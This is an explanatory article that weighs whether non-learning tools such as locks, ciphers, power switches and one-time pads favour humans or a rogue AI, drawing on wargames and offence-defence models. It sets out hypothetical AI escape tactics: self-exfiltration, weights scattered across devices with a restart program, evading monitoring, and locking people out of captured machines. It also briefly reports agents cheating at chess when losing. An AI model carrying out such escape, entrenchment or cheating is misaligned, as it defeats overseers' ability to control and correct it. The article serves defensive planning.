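# Do non-learning tools favour defenders or attackers in a conflict with advanced AI?

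## What is the question, and what counts as a non-learning tool?

A non-learning tool is a device, program, procedure or weapon whose makers fixed its behaviour instead of training it on data. Examples include padlocks, ciphers, circuit breakers, respirators and missiles, but not chatbots or spam filters that learned from examples. Researchers who plan for the possibility that an advanced AI escapes human control have begun to ask how much people could do against it with such tools, which they could use without trusting another AI. Because the AI could use most of these tools too, the question is both whether they could stop the AI or help people outlast it, and which side would gain more if both had them.

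Suppose that an AI system has copied itself from its developer's servers to several commercial data centres and is working against the people trying to switch it off. Officials meet to list what they could use against it. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a harsher version of this scenario as a game four times from spring 2025, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports what the players asked for. About a third of the fifty players were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts. They played members of the National Security Council and first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, had launched the attack, had spread through digital systems worldwide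 and were taking control of factories.

Much of what the players wanted involves no machine learning. They wanted to isolate data centres that the agents might have compromised, and to know which infrastructure to unplug before the agents reached it. They also asked for secure communications, backup systems and shutdown switches, which some thought manufacturers would have to build into the hardware. How they wanted to respond to the original attack depended heavily on whom they blamed, since a strike by China and an outbreak of rogue agents called for incompatible policies. But isolating data centres and hardening critical infrastructure made sense whoever was responsible. Many players doubted that anything would work well against agents that had already spread so far. The exercise is evidence of what people would want in a crisis, but not of whether those measures would work.

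### Misaligned, rogue and superintelligent AI

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen even when nobody means harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

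A misaligned system is not necessarily beyond human control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) says that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that people may also manage to control an unaligned one if they surround it with enough safety measures. A rogue AI is a misaligned AI that acts outside human control. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) uses the term similarly, for any system responsible for a loss-of-control event, in which AI operates outside human control and in ways that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more narrowly, as cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

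A single act of disobedience meets neither definition. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, separates loss of control from unsanctioned behaviour in controlled settings. It describes an experiment in which agents told to beat a chess engine cheated by manipulating the game when they were losing. "Rogue AI" also excludes what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which a society gradually hands its decisions to machines until it can no longer take them back. That is a different problem from facing an opponent that resists.

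Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. None exists today. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose treating it as another attacker, extraordinarily able but still bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to formalise and test.

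The question already arises for AI agents well below that level. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) bases its list of misaligned motives, such as self-preservation and power-seeking, partly on behaviour seen in existing language models. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Their evidence covers systems only up to mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, but that was before that summer's incidents with AI agents.

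### The line between non-learning tools and tool AI

Tool AI is a narrow learned system with little or no agency. Vermeer considers two kinds that people might release against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter/killer would have to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that no system could do both, because whatever restrains it may also make it lose.

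A circuit breaker does not pose this dilemma, because it has no aims that could turn out wrong and nobody has to wonder whether it behaves differently when tested. But it cannot adapt. It responds to the tenth attack exactly as it did to the first, so an opponent that finds a way round it can keep using that route until a person changes something. Vermeer compared tool AI with two non-learning options, shutting down the internet and using the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the ground, and thought tool AI more likely to work, though still highly speculative. Non-learning tools are still worth studying separately because they are what remains if people find, in the middle of a crisis, that they have no AI they can trust.

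A fixed tool can be complex, and people can change it. A bank's authorisation software may follow thousands of rules that engineers rewrite every month, but it is still a non-learning tool as long as the rules do not come from training. Procedures also count, such as a requirement that two people approve an action. Some devices combine fixed and learned parts. A missile with a trained image recogniser counts as a learned system to the extent that the recogniser determines where the missile goes.

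Software written by an AI can still be a non-learning tool. Bengio and colleagues note that AI could help convert old, vulnerable code into more secure forms. The converted program is a non-learning tool because it only follows its code and learns nothing when it runs. Whether to trust it is a separate question, since a misaligned model could have left a flaw in the code for later use, and that flaw would be present on every machine that ran the program. Human review can catch some of these flaws, as can formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. The proof covers only what the specification states.

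The same classification applies to tools a rogue AI might build for itself. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, imagines an AI that splits its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, among many consumer devices and leaves behind a program that monitors the news. If reports suggested that people were relaxing their countermeasures, the program would restart the AI. Gruetzemacher concedes that running a model across scattered devices might be impractically slow. But the monitoring program could be ordinary fixed code, which would make it a non-learning tool on the AI's side.

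### Who attacks and who defends

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend or achieve, relative to the defender, to succeed. Applying the term to a conflict with an AI requires care in identifying which side is the attacker and which is the defender.

At first the AI is the attacker. It needs something that people hold, perhaps more computers or the controls of a power station, and people can put ciphers, locks and air gaps (the absence of any network connection) in its way. Once the AI has established itself, the roles reverse. People have to find its copies and break into machines it controls, while the AI only has to keep one copy intact. Well-patched software that would have kept the AI out of a server can also keep people out once the AI controls it. Vermeer's digital vermin, for example, would have to break into computers that the rogue AI had occupied, and Vermeer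 points out that the plan assumes the AI has not already secured those computers against them.

A tool can therefore favour defence without favouring people. For example, engineers built the internet with so many alternative routes that damage in one place rarely brings it down. This protects hospitals and banks from an attacker but, on Vermeer's analysis, also makes it very hard for a government to shut the network down to isolate an AI.

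The roles can also overlap, since an AI may defend one data centre while it attacks another. The two sides need different things from a successful attack. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without the AI gaining control of anything. An AI that wants people out of its way may therefore only need to break what they depend on. People have less freedom to do the same, because cutting the power to an AI also cuts it to their own water pumps and hospitals.

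### Capability, spread and preparation

Whether a tool works depends on the situation, mainly on how capable the AI is, how far it has spread, and how much people prepared. Gruetzemacher distinguishes four cases by combining capability with "entrenchment", his term for how deeply a system has embedded itself in critical infrastructure.

| Capability | Entrenchment | Gruetzemacher's name | What it looks like |
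|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Nuisance rogue | Resists shutdown and could do harm, but poses no serious containment problem |
| High | Low | Self-exfiltration window | Has just got free and still depends on computers and networks that people can identify |
| Low | High | Swarm of self-replicating agents | Many modest agents across cloud services and consumer devices, hard to eradicate because they are everywhere |
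| High | High | Rogue AI | Capable, deeply embedded and ready for countermeasures |

Gruetzemacher uses "rogue AI" only for the bottom row, whereas Vermeer's broader definition could cover all four. The table shows that whether a power switch would work depends on the row. Cutting power to a data centre could stop the AI during the self-exfiltration window, but would have little effect on a swarm that also runs on home computers. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that shutting down computing clusters and networks works only if the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and a sophisticated AI may have moved elsewhere.

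Capability includes several separate abilities. An AI could be very good at programming and still be bad at hiding, which is why *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* scores the ability to evade monitoring separately from the ability to do harm. This distinction matters a good deal for the choice of tools, because an off switch is useful only if defenders know when to press it, and an AI that hides well makes that harder to know.

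People control preparation more directly than any other variable. The RAND players said that the United States had neither thought through nor built the means to find compromised systems and shut them down. Vermeer looked only at measures that one country could take alone and at short notice. He found them unlikely to be reliable and concluded that planning with partners before a crisis could open up options that do not exist once it has begun. Gruetzemacher goes further and argues that preparation can change what kind of crisis people face. For example, if hardware made autonomous robots stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic permission from equipment under human control, an AI that took over a robot factory would gain much less. People could then recover, though with heavy losses, from some situations that would otherwise have been unrecoverable. *The Loss of Control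 Playbook* (2025) similarly distinguishes "bounded" loss of control, which people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps heavy losses, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. Non-learning tools matter mainly while loss of control is still bounded, and for keeping it bounded.

The variables affect one another. A more capable AI will probably spread faster, and well-prepared networks will slow it down. All of them can also change over time, so the situation in the second row of the table can become the one in the fourth if nobody acts.

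### Preventing, containing, eradicating, surviving

People could want four different things from a defence, and a tool that delivers one of them may do nothing for the others.

Prevention means keeping the AI under human control, or keeping it from getting what it would need to do serious harm, for example by putting an air gap around a power station's control system. Containment begins after prevention has failed, and means stopping a rogue AI from spreading or acting further, without necessarily removing it. Gruetzemacher would target five things an AI needs to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electrical power. In his view, containment succeeds if the AI can no longer act freely.

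Eradication, the removal of every working copy, is a much harder standard to meet. Gruetzemacher warns that if people restore the network while a dormant copy remains, they are roughly back where they started. Vermeer finds that each of the internet shutdowns he examines could at best hinder or contain a rogue AI, and some other method would have to eradicate it. People would also have to organise that work without the internet while the shutdown was in force.

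Survival means that people stay alive and keep enough of their society working to continue resisting or to rebuild. Respirators, food stocks and hand-operated controls serve this purpose without acting on the AI. They protect people from what the AI does and from the side effects of human countermeasures. Gruetzemacher estimates that an emergency shutdown of power and industry could affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Survival therefore also affects containment. A government can credibly threaten to cut off electricity if it expects its population to get through a month without it. If it expects mass deaths, it will hesitate, possibly until the AI has spread too far for a shutdown to matter.

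## How can one tell whether a tool favours attack or defence?

Respirators might make a government more ready to act against a rogue AI, but people hired by the AI could also wear them while releasing a pathogen. Judging which side gains more requires a measure of advantage. Scholars of international relations have argued about how to define one since the 1970s, mostly with armies and borders in mind.

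Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the idea its classic form in 1978. He asked why states that want nothing from others still end up fighting. Part of his answer was that when attack has the advantage, attacking becomes the best way for a state to protect what it already has. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, built on this and listed ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely, including faster arms races, greater secrecy and larger rewards for striking first. Most of these concern how governments react to one another's fears, so they apply less well to a rogue AI than the narrower idea that the outcome of an attack depends on what each side can achieve with its resources, as well as on how much each side has.

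### What to measure

The most common measure is a ratio of costs. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $1 million and the attacker must spend $3 million to win, the ratio is 3:1. On this measure, a tool favours defence if it raises the ratio.

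Van Evera also considers how likely a determined aggressor would be to conquer a state with comparable resources. For purely military contests, one of the measures he suggests is the ratio of losses when an attacking force meets a defending force of equal cost, which reflects damage rather than victory. He treats these as different ways of measuring the same thing, and for armies fighting over ground they probably do rise and fall together.

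Whether other tools favour attack or defence can depend on the measure used. Respirators handed out across a city barely affect an AI's chance of starting an outbreak, but they reduce the number of people the outbreak kills. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case. Van Evera holds that they gave defence an overwhelming advantage after 1945. That makes sense if the attacker's aim is conquest, since a state that can retaliate with hydrogen bombs is very hard to conquer. But they favour an attacker whose aim is destruction more than any earlier weapon did, and destruction is the relevant measure for an AI that only needs to break what people depend on.

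Van Evera thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls a period offence-dominant when attack is merely easier than usual. By that standard, a tool can favour attack even if attacking remains harder than defending.

Jack Levy, another political scientist, surveyed this literature in 1984. He found that writers used the term to mean the ease of taking territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs or the incentive to strike first, and he concluded that it was too vague to be useful in theory. Glaser and Kaufmann later tried to answer two such criticisms, that the balance has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it.

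Levy's objection still applies to sweeping statements such as "cyberspace favours attackers", but it is much weaker once somebody specifies who is attacking, what they want and how they would go about it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, accept that restriction and often prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance instead of "the" balance. For example, an AI might have rented 10,000 servers and want to copy itself onto a hospital's network within a week. There is an answer to whether it would be less likely to succeed if the hospital's computers ran only programs on an approved list, even if that answer is hard to find.

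### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

A fixed ratio such as 3:1 contains a hidden assumption. If $3 million just beats $1 million, then $6 million must just beat $2 million, and so on up. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop this assumption. They start from what economists call a contest success function, which gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

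Here A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and S is whatever counts as success, such as square kilometres taken or computers broken into. The function yields two measures of the balance. The first is D divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect to reach a chosen level of success, so a larger value means an easier attack. The second is how well the attacker does when the ratio of the two investments is fixed, for example at one to one. Both measures depend on D, so the balance can change as both sides invest more, even if the ratio of their investments stays the same.

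Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a ground invasion. Suppose the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border and needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. One unit is the most troops that can usefully fit at one point. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker sends a full unit to as many points as its numbers allow.

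With one unit on each side, the attacker's full unit meets a tenth of a unit of defence, and under the model's simple rule for losses 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through. With four units each, the figure drops back to 0.8. With five it is zero, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot fit more than one unit at any of them.

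Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first, more troops help the attacker pour through gaps, but later they help the defender close them. Van Evera noticed a similar pattern in the First World War, when large armies helped attackers until they grew big enough to cover a whole frontier and nobody could march around them. In 1940 the German plan relied on a gap of this kind in France's defences. The Maginot Line of fortifications did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have fared notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

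The pattern does not hold everywhere, but Garfinkel and Dafoe give conditions that together are enough to produce it. A defender must be nearly safe at any point it fully covers, and must be able to cover every point if it spends enough. At lower levels of spending, the attacker must be able to find a badly covered point and gain something by getting through there.

Missile defence probably fails the requirement that the defender can cover everything. Suppose that a ship fires D interceptors, spread evenly over A incoming missiles. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is then:

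E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If there is one interceptor per missile, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.8, ten missiles produce four hits and a hundred produce forty. The ship takes ten times as many hits even though it has matched the attacker's increase. It could prevent this only by launching enough interceptors to block every path through the air, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would interfere with one another. Defensive drones might be able to block every path, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this far from certain.

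### One hundred flaws

Software suits the model better than ships do, because a program contains a finite number of flaws and a flaw that the defender has repaired is of no use to the attacker. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the program's makers and users do not. Let N be the number of flaws in the defender's systems, and measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. Garfinkel and Dafoe then give the number of zero-days the attacker can expect as:

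E[S] = min{N, A} × (N − min{N, D}) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. On average, the attacker finds 100 × p flaws, and the defender misses a share 1 − p of those, so the attacker has 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws.

When p is 0.1, both sides search poorly and the attacker finds 9 flaws that the defender missed. At 0.5 the number rises to 25, because each side finds half the flaws and the defender has missed half of those the attacker finds. It falls back to 9 at 0.9 and to about 1 at 0.99. Better searching on both sides therefore helps the attacker until p reaches 0.5 and helps the defender after that.

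The pattern is the same, but more alarming, when measured by how many flaws an attacker must find to get one that is usable. If the defender finds 50 of the 100 flaws, the attacker needs to find only two on average. If the defender finds 90, the attacker needs ten, and if the defender finds 99, the attacker has to find all 100.

All of this assumes that the two sides improve together. In a conflict with an advanced AI they may not, particularly if people no longer trust any AI to search for flaws on their behalf. If the attacker finds 90 per cent of the flaws and the defender still finds only 50 per cent, the attacker has 45 usable flaws, the worst result so far for the defender. If the defender finds 90 per cent and the attacker 50 per cent, the attacker has 5.

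A non-learning tool can help by removing flaws before anyone looks for them, as a programming language does when it rules out a whole class of mistakes. Suppose such a tool removes half the flaws at random.

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Usable flaws, starting from 100 | Usable flaws, starting from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 4.5 |
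| 99% | 99% | about 1 | about 0.5 |
| 90% | 50% | 45 | 22.5 |

The tool halves every figure, regardless of which side searches better. Against the strong attacker in the last row, it helps as much as raising the defender's success rate from 50 to 75 per cent, without the defender having to search any better. A rogue AI would get the same benefit if it used the tool to secure computers it had already taken over.

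How much the tool helps depends on which flaws it removes. The attacker in the last row still has 45 flaws if the tool removes only those the defender would have found anyway, and none if it removes exactly those the defender would have missed. Knowing that a technique "eliminates half of all vulnerabilities" is therefore little help in judging the balance until somebody checks whether the remaining half includes the ones that attackers use.

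Counting flaws can also overstate the defender's gain, because a single flaw is sometimes enough for an attack. If there are 100 flaws and both sides find 99 per cent of them, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. If a tool first removes half the flaws, that chance falls to 39 per cent. But if both sides find only 90 per cent, the attacker's chance is still about 99 per cent with 50 flaws. So when one flaw gives the attacker everything it wants, removing half of them achieves very little until the defender is close to finding them all. Partial removal helps much more if the attacker needs several flaws in a row, for example to get from an office computer to the controls of a power station.

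Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out several practical factors, not all of which favour the same side. It treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated, but if both sides use similar tools they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. The model also leaves out new flaws added during the contest, although every software update can add some. And it counts a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. If defenders find 99 of 100 flaws but install repairs for only 80 per cent of those, an attacker who also finds 99 per cent of flaws has about 21 ways in instead of one. At that stage, a dependable way of installing repairs would help the defender more than a better way of finding flaws.

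Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019, when people inspecting code by hand still found flaws that automated tools missed. The model gives the shape of the curve, but only studies of AI in cyber conflict can show where today's software lies on it.

### Does the balance ever change much?

People who doubt that AI will upset the balance can point to history. Estimates of war deaths per head of population from 1400 to 2013 vary widely from year to year but show almost no long-run trend, even though weapons advanced from swords to nuclear bombs. Since the 1970s, the cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold, and cyberattacks have persisted without bringing down the internet economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks.

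One possible explanation is that nearly every attacker is also a defender. An invading state has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have secrets of their own to protect. A new weapon is also hard to keep secret, so whoever invents one can expect to face it before long and has good reason to work on a counter.

Deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance, though. When defence is strong, wars can drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did, while a very strong attacker may win quickly and kill fewer. The death rate can therefore stay flat while the balance swings widely, and military historians describe several such swings. Van Evera writes that castles and cavalry favoured the defender in the late Middle Ages until cannon made the walls vulnerable, and that new methods of fortification then restored the defender's advantage. Machine guns, barbed wire, trenches and railways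 gave defenders an enormous advantage in the First World War, but tanks and the tactics that went with them had removed it by 1945.

Even a brief advantage for attackers can have permanent effects. If a better-armed neighbour wipes out a people, a later shift in favour of defenders does not help them. Many societies have disappeared in this way, and four states (Russia, Canada, China and the United States) now hold about 30 per cent of the world's land. An AI that wanted to take control permanently would need an advantage only once, and only for long enough to do so.

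The explanation from shared vulnerability also fits an AI badly, because people have biological weaknesses that an AI need not share. If an AI made the air unbreathable, people would need sealed shelters with filtered air to stay alive, while the AI's servers could carry on much as before. The AI would not have to invent a defence against its own weapon, or worry much about people copying it. It would have this advantage only if it no longer needed human workers to repair its machines and keep the electricity flowing, which is a demanding condition. People have some advantages of the same kind, since they can live without microchips and an AI cannot. The historical record is weak evidence about such a conflict, because it covers wars between human beings, who share the same biological weaknesses.

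Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concede in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* that attempts to forecast such swings in the balance have often failed. Before 1914, most analysts did not realise how far machine guns and barbed wire had already shifted it towards defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe think people can forecast better when a technology only supplies more of something familiar, as when Britain and Germany raced to build more battleships of a type both already had. A new kind of weapon is harder to judge, because attackers and defenders learn how to use it partly by trial and error. Their own model applies to the easier case, so it can help with an AI that finds known types of flaw faster but is of little help with one that invents a new type of attack.

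### The same tool in different hands

Forecasting is difficult partly because the balance between attack and defence does not depend on a device alone. Van Evera writes that technology is "only one part of the picture", alongside geography, politics, alliances and the way armies deploy. Railways helped defenders in the First World War because defenders could rush troops to a threatened point on their own lines. Invaders could not use those lines, since the retreating side tore them up and track widths often differed between countries. If the tracks had been left intact and their widths had matched, the same railways would have carried the invasion.

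The way forces are deployed can make attack easier for both sides at once. Between 1939 and 1941, Stalin moved most of the Red Army out of strong fortifications and forward into newly seized territory. This put the army in a better position to attack Germany, but also made it far easier for Germany to attack, as the invasion of 1941 showed.

Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, reach a similar conclusion about a current weapon. They use indicators from Glaser and Kaufmann to assess drones in Taiwan's plans for resisting China. They argue that drones can strengthen the defence by wearing down an invasion force and disrupting its supplies, but only if Taiwan buys them at a sensible price, can keep producing them under pressure and changes how its forces fight. Drones that arrive too late, or that nobody has trained to use, do not shift the balance.

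Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that whether an AI system favours offence or defence depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, and is not built into the technology. The same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They still expect attackers to have an edge in many cases, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. In the patching example above, the attacker needs only one unrepaired machine, whereas the defender needs thousands of organisations to install the repair.

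Non-learning tools are less flexible than the systems that Corsi and colleagues have in mind. Nobody can retrain a respirator to do something else, so its uses are easier to list in advance. But a tool with one fixed function can still have opposite effects in different conflicts. Sealing a country's borders makes an invasion harder, but it may also remove a hostile neighbour's main reason for not releasing a pathogen, which is the fear that the disease would spread back across the border.

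People become the attackers once a rogue AI has taken over a machine, so any piece of infrastructure has one balance between attack and defence before a takeover and another after it. Suppose that strong locks, encryption and well-made software force the AI to spend three times as much on breaking into a data centre as its owners spend on guarding it. Once the AI is inside and has changed the keys, suppose people must spend ten times as much on removing it as it spends on staying. Both ratios favour the defender, but in the second case the defender is the AI. Hardening the data centre further could raise both ratios. Whether that is good for people depends on how likely the stronger locks are to keep the AI out, and on whether the owners have kept a way back in that the AI cannot close, such as a power switch that only a person standing next to it can operate.

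## Are there limits that even a superintelligent attacker cannot pass?

A program, however clever, cannot operate a switch that works only by hand unless it can get somebody to press it. In a 2025 RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater say they think people could build many more safeguards that do not depend on outthinking the attacker. They hypothesise that engineers could use the limits of computation, information theory and physics to make such safeguards reliable even against a superintelligence. They do not claim that any defence would be perfect, and they would count it as a gain if a safeguard only delayed or exposed an attack.

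A limit is most useful to defenders if it holds for the strongest attacker anyone can imagine. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* considers a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability or arbitrarily large computing resources that still obeys physical law. Anything impossible for such a system is also impossible for a weaker one, so defenders can rely on this kind of limit without guessing how capable a real AI is.

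But even a real limit on one task is not a limit on what the AI can achieve overall. An AI might be unable to guess a password, for example, and still have no trouble stealing it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that AI need not stay weak just because many problems require steeply more computation as they grow, because an AI can add resources and a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate reward.

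Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore borrow a four-part framework from security engineering. Primitives are the basic building blocks, which rest on mathematics or physics. Protocols define how the primitives work together, and practices add the real-world constraints that keep the protocols usable. A threat model describes exactly what the attacker can do.

Suppose a grid operator wants to be able to order a substation to cut power to a data centre. The primitive might be a cipher that nobody can undo without the key. The protocol might number every order so that an attacker cannot reuse a recorded one. The practices would cover who holds the key and what the staff do when the equipment fails. The system may be secure under a threat model in which the attacker can read and alter everything on the line but cannot enter the building, yet worthless against an attacker who can bribe a technician.

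### AIvan and the one-time pad

Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine Alice sending Bob a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. They raise AIvan's powers step by step, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and add safeguards as they go. If AIvan can find keys on computers it can reach, Alice and Bob move their keys offline. An offline computer still gives off faint radio signals, so they put it inside Faraday shielding, a conducting enclosure that blocks the signals. They adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers, in case AIvan uses one to attack their encryption. Finally, they stop relying on hard mathematical problems and use a one-time pad, a truly random key as long as the message.

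AIvan cannot break a one-time pad just by thinking harder. To see why, number the letters from 0 for A to 25 for Z. Alice adds a random number to each letter of her message and goes back to 0 whenever the total passes 25. If the message is STAY and the random key is HCOJ, she sends ZVOH. AIvan can try every possible key, but NHTD turns ZVOH into MOVE, and other keys turn it into every other four-letter word. All of these keys were equally likely, so nothing in ZVOH favours one word over another. In general, for any intercepted text C and any possible message M of the same length, exactly one key connects them, and so:

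P(M | C) = P(M)

Seeing the intercepted text does not change the probability of any message for AIvan. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, published the proof in 1949. The proof holds regardless of AIvan's intelligence or computing power. AIvan may still guess that Alice will write STAY because it knows her well, but intercepting the message does not improve the guess.

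The proof holds only if the key is random, secret and as long as everything Alice and Bob will ever send, and if they never use any part of it twice. If they reuse any part, AIvan can subtract one intercepted text from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between two ordinary messages. During the Second World War the Soviet Union issued some pages of its pads twice, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages.

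Somebody also has to deliver the key beforehand by a route that AIvan does not control. A one-terabyte drive holds enough key for 100 million messages of ten kilobytes each, so storage is no longer a problem. But every pair of correspondents needs a separate pad, and 1,000 offices that all wanted to talk to one another would need 499,500 pads. One-time pads could protect messages between a few dozen command posts in a crisis, but could not replace the encryption on the internet.

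A pad also doesn't stop AIvan from altering a message. If AIvan correctly guesses that ZVOH stands for STAY, it can send Bob TQJN instead, which Bob will decrypt as MOVE. AIvan can do this without knowing the key. Alice and Bob can add an authentication code that makes a forgery extremely unlikely to succeed, however much computing power AIvan has. AIvan could still jam the line.

The last step of the example is also weaker than it looks. However intelligent the attacker is, a one-time pad protects a message only if the attacker can't see the pad or the unencrypted message. Alice has to write the message somewhere and Bob has to read it, so if AIvan's new physics let it see through their shielding, it could read the message directly or copy the pad.

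The same proof would also apply to a rogue AI's messages. Two copies of the AI could share a file of random numbers before they separated and use it to encrypt their messages, which people who intercepted them could never decipher. A government would still gain from orders that an AI could not read or forge, but it could not learn the AI's plans by listening in.

### How much energy would it take to guess a key?

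Most encryption uses a short key again and again, which means that an attacker could in principle try every possible key. Physics appears to set a minimum price for this. Landauer's limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, is the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the limit is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules. The table below assumes that testing a key requires erasing only one bit, which is very generous to the attacker.

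| Key length | Possible keys | Minimum energy to try them all | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 9.8 × 10^17 joules | About 270 terawatt-hours, or 1 per cent of the electricity the world generates in a year |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | 3.3 × 10^56 joules | The energy from converting the entire mass of about two billion suns |

The figure for 128 bits is low enough that a large country could power the search, so Landauer's limit alone does not rule it out. The search is infeasible today because real computers use far more energy than the limit and because it would take too long. If each test erased 10,000 bits, the search would use about 90 years of the world's electricity. A billion machines that each tested a trillion keys per second would need about 11 billion years. For a 256-bit key, even the theoretical minimum is out of reach. With computers running at 2.7 kelvin,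 the temperature of deep space, the search would still need the mass-energy of about 17 million suns.

But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation in reversible steps and erase almost nothing. Nobody has built a reversible computer that could search for keys on this scale, but the possibility means that the figures in the table are not a true minimum. A defender facing such a machine would have to rely on the number of steps in the search and the time they take.

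A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm can search through N keys in roughly the square root of N steps, so a 128-bit key takes about 2^64 steps. At a billion steps per second, one machine would need almost 600 years. Because the steps have to follow one another, a million machines would be only a thousand times faster, but that is enough to finish in about seven months. A 256-bit key raises the number of steps to about 2^128, which restores the safety margin. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better than Grover's if the attacker has to search blindly.

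Nobody has proved that the attacker must search blindly. Every cipher in common use depends on the assumption that it contains no exploitable pattern, and a sufficiently good mathematician might find one. Complexity theory offers limited reassurance because, as *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, its results mainly concern methods that solve every instance of a problem. A problem can be very hard in its worst cases but easy in the cases that a cipher produces. The main evidence that a cipher is strong is that many experts have tried and failed to break it, and until recently all of those experts were human.

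### AI systems that break ciphers

Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, gave five AI models the source code of 191 ciphers and related schemes. Most of the schemes had been candidates in competitions that NIST, the American standards agency, runs to choose new standards. To break a scheme, a model had to write a program that won a precisely defined game, such as recovering a secret key from a separate computer. The program had to win again when the researchers reran it with new secrets. Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. The weakest model broke 32 of these and the strongest, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42.

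The models did much worse on the other 142 schemes, for which nobody had published an attack fast enough for the test. Between them they broke 14 at full strength. Of those, ten had errors in their sample code, two had gaps in their specifications, and only two had flawed designs. One of the flawed designs was SpoC, a scheme for small devices. Two models independently found that they could recover its entire 128-bit key after asking it to encrypt two messages, one of them empty.

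When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 easier schemes. The extra time mostly let it finish attacks it had already identified. This suggests that defenders should not be reassured when an AI fails to break a scheme in a short test. However, most of the extra full-strength breaks among the harder schemes again came from coding errors.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, claimed further progress on the same benchmark in November 2026. One example it gives is Blender-256, a hash function, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint. As of July, models had exploited only errors in Blender's code. MiniMax says that its internal model broke the design itself and could produce two inputs with the same fingerprint in 0.36 to 2.3 seconds.

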